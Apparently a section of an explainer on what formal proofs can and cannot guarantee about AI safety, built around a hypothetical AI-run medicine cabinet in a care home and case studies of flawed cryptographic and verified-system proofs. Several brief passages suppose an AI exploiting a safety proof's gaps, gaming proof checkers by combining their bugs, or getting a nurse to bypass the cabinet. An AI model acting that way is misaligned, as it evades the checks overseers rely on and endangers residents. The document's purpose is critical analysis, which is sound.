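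Suppose the firm shows the buyer its theorem that the cabinet never releases more of a drug for one resident in one day than the maximum in a pharmacist's table. That guarantee is useful, but it is much narrower than the advertised claim. Two drugs can be dangerous together even if each is within its limit. A resident can die because the cabinet released no insulin. The assistant can also give a nurse bad advice, which never passes through the cabinet.

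This theorem is about actions, and a runtime guard on the cabinet's lock could enforce it. A theorem about aims might be that the assistant never requests a dose it believes is dangerous. The advertised claim is about outcomes, and proving even the narrower claim that no drug ever poisons a resident would require a model of the residents' bodies and of everything else they swallow.

If the property is too narrow, a resident is eventually harmed even though every release in the log obeyed the rule. If the theorem covers only the assistant's aims, the log will contain a harmful request that the assistant believed was safe. A buyer can often find a gap in the property sooner by having someone break the system on purpose and checking whether the proof still passes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, did this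 to IronFleet, a verified program that keeps copies of the same data on several servers. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so IronFleet contains code to avoid carrying out the same request twice. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew the specification left this out, and that the consistency property they set out to prove did not include it. A bank that relied on the proof would therefore have no guarantee against paying the same bill twice.

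### Rabin's encryption scheme

Cryptographers learned early how much a proof depends on the environment it assumes. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI, describes an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 with a proof of its security. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a message, written as a number, the sender squares it, divides the result by n and sends the remainder.

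With the tiny primes 7 and 11, n is 77. Squaring the message 10 gives 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Four numbers below 77 produce 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Someone who knows the primes can quickly find all four and pick the one that makes sense as a message.

Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at “Provable Security”*, explain why breaking the scheme is as hard as finding the primes. Suppose a spy had a program that could decrypt any message. The spy chooses 10, encrypts it and gives the program the result, 23. Four numbers encrypt to 23 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and nothing in the input shows which one the spy chose, so half the time the program returns 32 or 45. If it returns 45, the spy subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and computers find common factors very quickly. If it returns 10 or 67, the spy tries again with another number. The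 chance of failing 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Anyone who could decrypt messages could therefore factor n. Most experts believe that factoring is extremely hard when n is large enough, but nobody has proved it.

Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the same steps can be used as an attack. A spy might trick the recipient into decrypting some numbers, perhaps by posing as a customer who has lost data. The recipient then takes the program's place, and about 20 replies will almost certainly reveal the primes, which let the spy read every later message. Rabin's theorem is still true, but it applies only to a spy who sees encrypted messages and never gets anyone to decrypt them.

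Even a little help from the recipient can let an attacker decrypt a message. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a standard version of another scheme, RSA, in which the recipient's computer reported an error whenever a decrypted message had the wrong format. An attacker could send many altered copies of an intercepted message, note which ones caused errors and work out the original. Other attackers have measured a device's power use or the radiation it gives off, which security proofs usually leave out.

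In all these cases, the failure shows up as an event that the world model does not allow. The care home's proof might assume that residents take only what the cabinet releases. If a visitor brings in painkillers, a resident may take a double dose while the cabinet's count stays correct. A nurse who finds the packet in a bedside drawer has discovered a broken assumption, perhaps before anyone is hurt. The assistant could also break the assumption by asking a nurse to fetch another dose from the spare stock. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) repeats a remark by Brian Snow that security proofs help attackers, because they show which kinds of attack are not worth trying. A capable AI with a mistaken goal could use a safety proof in the same way.

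### Does the proof describe the running system?

Researchers compared ACAS X with the system in their theorem and found millions of mismatches. A mismatch between the Bluetooth wireless standard and a proof about it went unnoticed for nine years. When two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key, each sends the other the x and y coordinates of a point on a curve. Each device then displays a six-digit number calculated partly from these points, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved that this procedure is secure.

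In Lindell's proof, the six digits depend on both coordinates of each point, but in real Bluetooth devices they depended only on the x coordinates. Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker between the two devices could therefore replace both y coordinates with zero without changing the digits. A quarter of the time, both devices then ended up with zero as their secret key, which the attacker also knew. Koblitz and Menezes report that the attack worked on every implementation of Bluetooth.

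A good proof comes with a list of places to look for such mismatches. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* provides one for that project's operating-system core. The proof covers the program's C code and, on some processors, the machine code that actually runs. It does not cover:

- about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the system;
- the hardware, including how the processor manages its fast temporary memory;
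- devices that write directly to memory and could overwrite the program;
- secrets that leak through how long an operation takes.

With this list, a reviewer can concentrate on a few small pieces rather than thousands of lines. The project's maintainers advise anyone worried about the proof to start with these assumptions.

Fonseca and colleagues' results support that advice. They spent more than eight months examining IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools, and eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk. For example, when a Verdi server restarted after a crash, it tried to open a file of saved data. If that failed for a temporary reason, such as too many files being open, the server treated the file as missing and gave answers as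 if the earlier operations had never happened.

Another Verdi server crashed when a second server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The crash happened in code generated from the proved program, which ran out of one kind of memory. The proof did not cover how much memory the program would need.

The clearest sign of a mismatch is that the system does something the theorem rules out. For example, the care home's guard might get the date from a clock that the proof does not cover. If the clock jumps forward a day after a power cut, the guard starts a new count and can release a second day's tablets immediately. The log would then show two full doses dated a day apart, though a nurse remembers handing them out within an hour of each other.

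### What happens after an update

A buyer should check that the firm's proof covers the version it installed, because changes that seem harmless may not be. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published a faster variant of a method for agreeing on secret keys, with a security proof. The original designers had added a check to stop a known attack, but he left it out because his proof did not seem to need it. Koblitz and Menezes recount that the proof turned out to have flaws and that some versions of the new method were open to that attack.

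Some developers now rerun their proofs automatically. Bhargavan (2026) says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that his company, Cryspen, verifies its cryptographic code again before accepting any change. This catches changes that break the proof before they reach the running system.

Rerunning a proof does not catch a change in what the numbers mean, because the proof compares only the numbers themselves. Suppose the firm adds liquid medicines to the cabinet, and the guard compares a dose of 5 millilitres with a limit of 500 milligrams. It allows the dose because 5 is less than 500. But if each millilitre contains 200 milligrams of the drug, the resident receives 1,000 milligrams, twice the limit.

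Retraining the language model does not affect the theorem about the cabinet. But if the system can replace the guard, the buyer should ask what has to approve the replacement, because Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own successors.

### Who or what checked the proof?

Experts can miss errors even in short proofs. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a method for digital signatures with a four-page security proof. Two years later, other researchers easily broke the method and found an error in the proof. Koblitz and Menezes list ten important security proofs with errors that others found later. The error in one of these proofs, for a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption, went unnoticed for seven years.

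A proof can contain an error and still reach a true conclusion. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, collects examples from mathematics. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of reviews, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. This anecdote is less reassuring for security, where attackers look for the exceptions. Some encryption methods with faulty proofs turned out to be completely insecure.

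Computers check long proofs much more reliably than people do, but proof-checking programs have bugs too. If one of its components crashed, IronFleet's verification tool could approve any program, because the tool read the component's first message and ignored the one reporting the crash. Anyone can test for this by giving the tool a program known to be wrong.

Release notes from Lean (2026), the proof language from the previous section, describe a subtler problem, a July bug that made the checker accept specially constructed proofs of any statement, even a false one. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It passed both Lean and an older version of an independent checker by exploiting a different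 bug in each.

If each checker independently accepted one bad proof in 10,000, both would accept the same bad proof about once in 100 million. But this proof's construction exploited both bugs, so the failures were not independent. An AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find such combinations too. A second checker is still useful because a bad proof must then get past two programs, but both need to be up to date.

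The assumptions inside the proof also need checking. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny file that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. The file relied on an extra axiom that makes Lean accept the results of compiled code, and a bug made some of those results wrong. A buyer should ask to see the output of Lean's command that lists every axiom a proof uses, which revealed the extra one here.

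### Do verified systems fail less often?

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the three verified systems' procedure for keeping several servers in agreement, which is the hardest part to write. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they found 12 bugs in that part. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But verification does add a layer of protection, because a mistake in proved code gets through only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it.

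Comparing proved and unproved parts of the same program avoids some of these difficulties. The seL4 project reports no failures to match the specification in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the system. These are the project's own figures, but many outsiders have used the software and could have reported a failure.

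An outsider ran a similar comparison in 2026 on a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI attacked the program with more than 105 million test inputs. The AI found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs. It also found a way to crash the program through an unverified part that reads archive files.

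The record in cryptography is more disputed. Bhargavan says that in nine years of use, the verified library HACL* had two bugs in its specifications, and that most of its other bugs were in unverified connecting code. In February 2026 he wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux. Symbolic Software (2026) replied with three, two in a specification and one in a proof. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

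This evidence supports using proofs, but it comes from programs whose purpose is easy to state. A compression program has to return the original file, and nobody has a similarly short definition of "never harms anyone".

### Putting odds on each part

Suppose an expert studies the cabinet and gives these odds, which are only illustrative:

| What has to be true | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification is right | 90% |
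| The world model covers conditions in the home | 95% |
| The running code matches the proved code | 99% |
| The proof is correct | 99.99% |

If the four claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 85 per cent. The proof is already the most certain of the four, so making it perfect would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Raising the probability that the specification is right from 90 to 95 per cent would add almost five points.

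The four may not be independent. A firm that misunderstands care homes could easily get both the specification and the world model wrong. Even so, the chances of failure add up to about 16 per cent, so the chance that all four are right is at least about 84 per cent. It is at most 90 per cent, which is the chance that the specification is right.

The 85 per cent is the chance that the safety argument works, but the cabinet may be harmless even if the argument fails. If half of the failures would hurt nobody, the cabinet has about a 92 per cent chance of being safe. The 90 per cent for the specification assumes that the buyer only wants to prevent overdoses. That figure should be close to zero for the claim that the assistant never harms anyone, because a table of maximum doses does not define harm.

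### Should anyone say "provably safe"?

Jilk wants people to stop using words such as "guarantee", "ensure" and "prove" when they discuss the safety of general AI. He argues that comparing every risk with perfect safety draws effort away from what people can control. He accepts that formal methods may give some confidence that one approach is safer than another.

Muehlhauser agrees that nobody can be completely certain, because the specification or the reasoning may be wrong. MIRI's staff try to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" for that reason, though Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008. But Muehlhauser defends proofs as more precise than any other method and a useful addition to testing. MIRI later described proofs about AGI as "especially strong probabilistic evidence". Muehlhauser and Jilk therefore disagree more about whether proof deserves so much attention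 than about whether it can give certainty.

Koblitz and Menezes have a more practical objection to the word "proof". Most people accept a proved theorem without question and don't expect to understand its proof, so they may stop looking for weaknesses. Koblitz and Menezes prefer "argument" because people feel free to read an argument and disagree with it. Dickson made a similar complaint about the word "guaranteed" in Guaranteed Safe AI.

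The word "proved" is useful because it distinguishes a deduction that covers every permitted case from a test that covers a sample. The trouble comes when people attach it to "safe" and leave out the conditions. The care-home firm could write: "We have proved that version 3.2 of the cabinet's software never releases more than the daily maximum in the attached table, as long as the clock is right and the drawers contain the correct tablets." With the conditions stated, a nurse can check the clock and a pharmacist can check the drawers.
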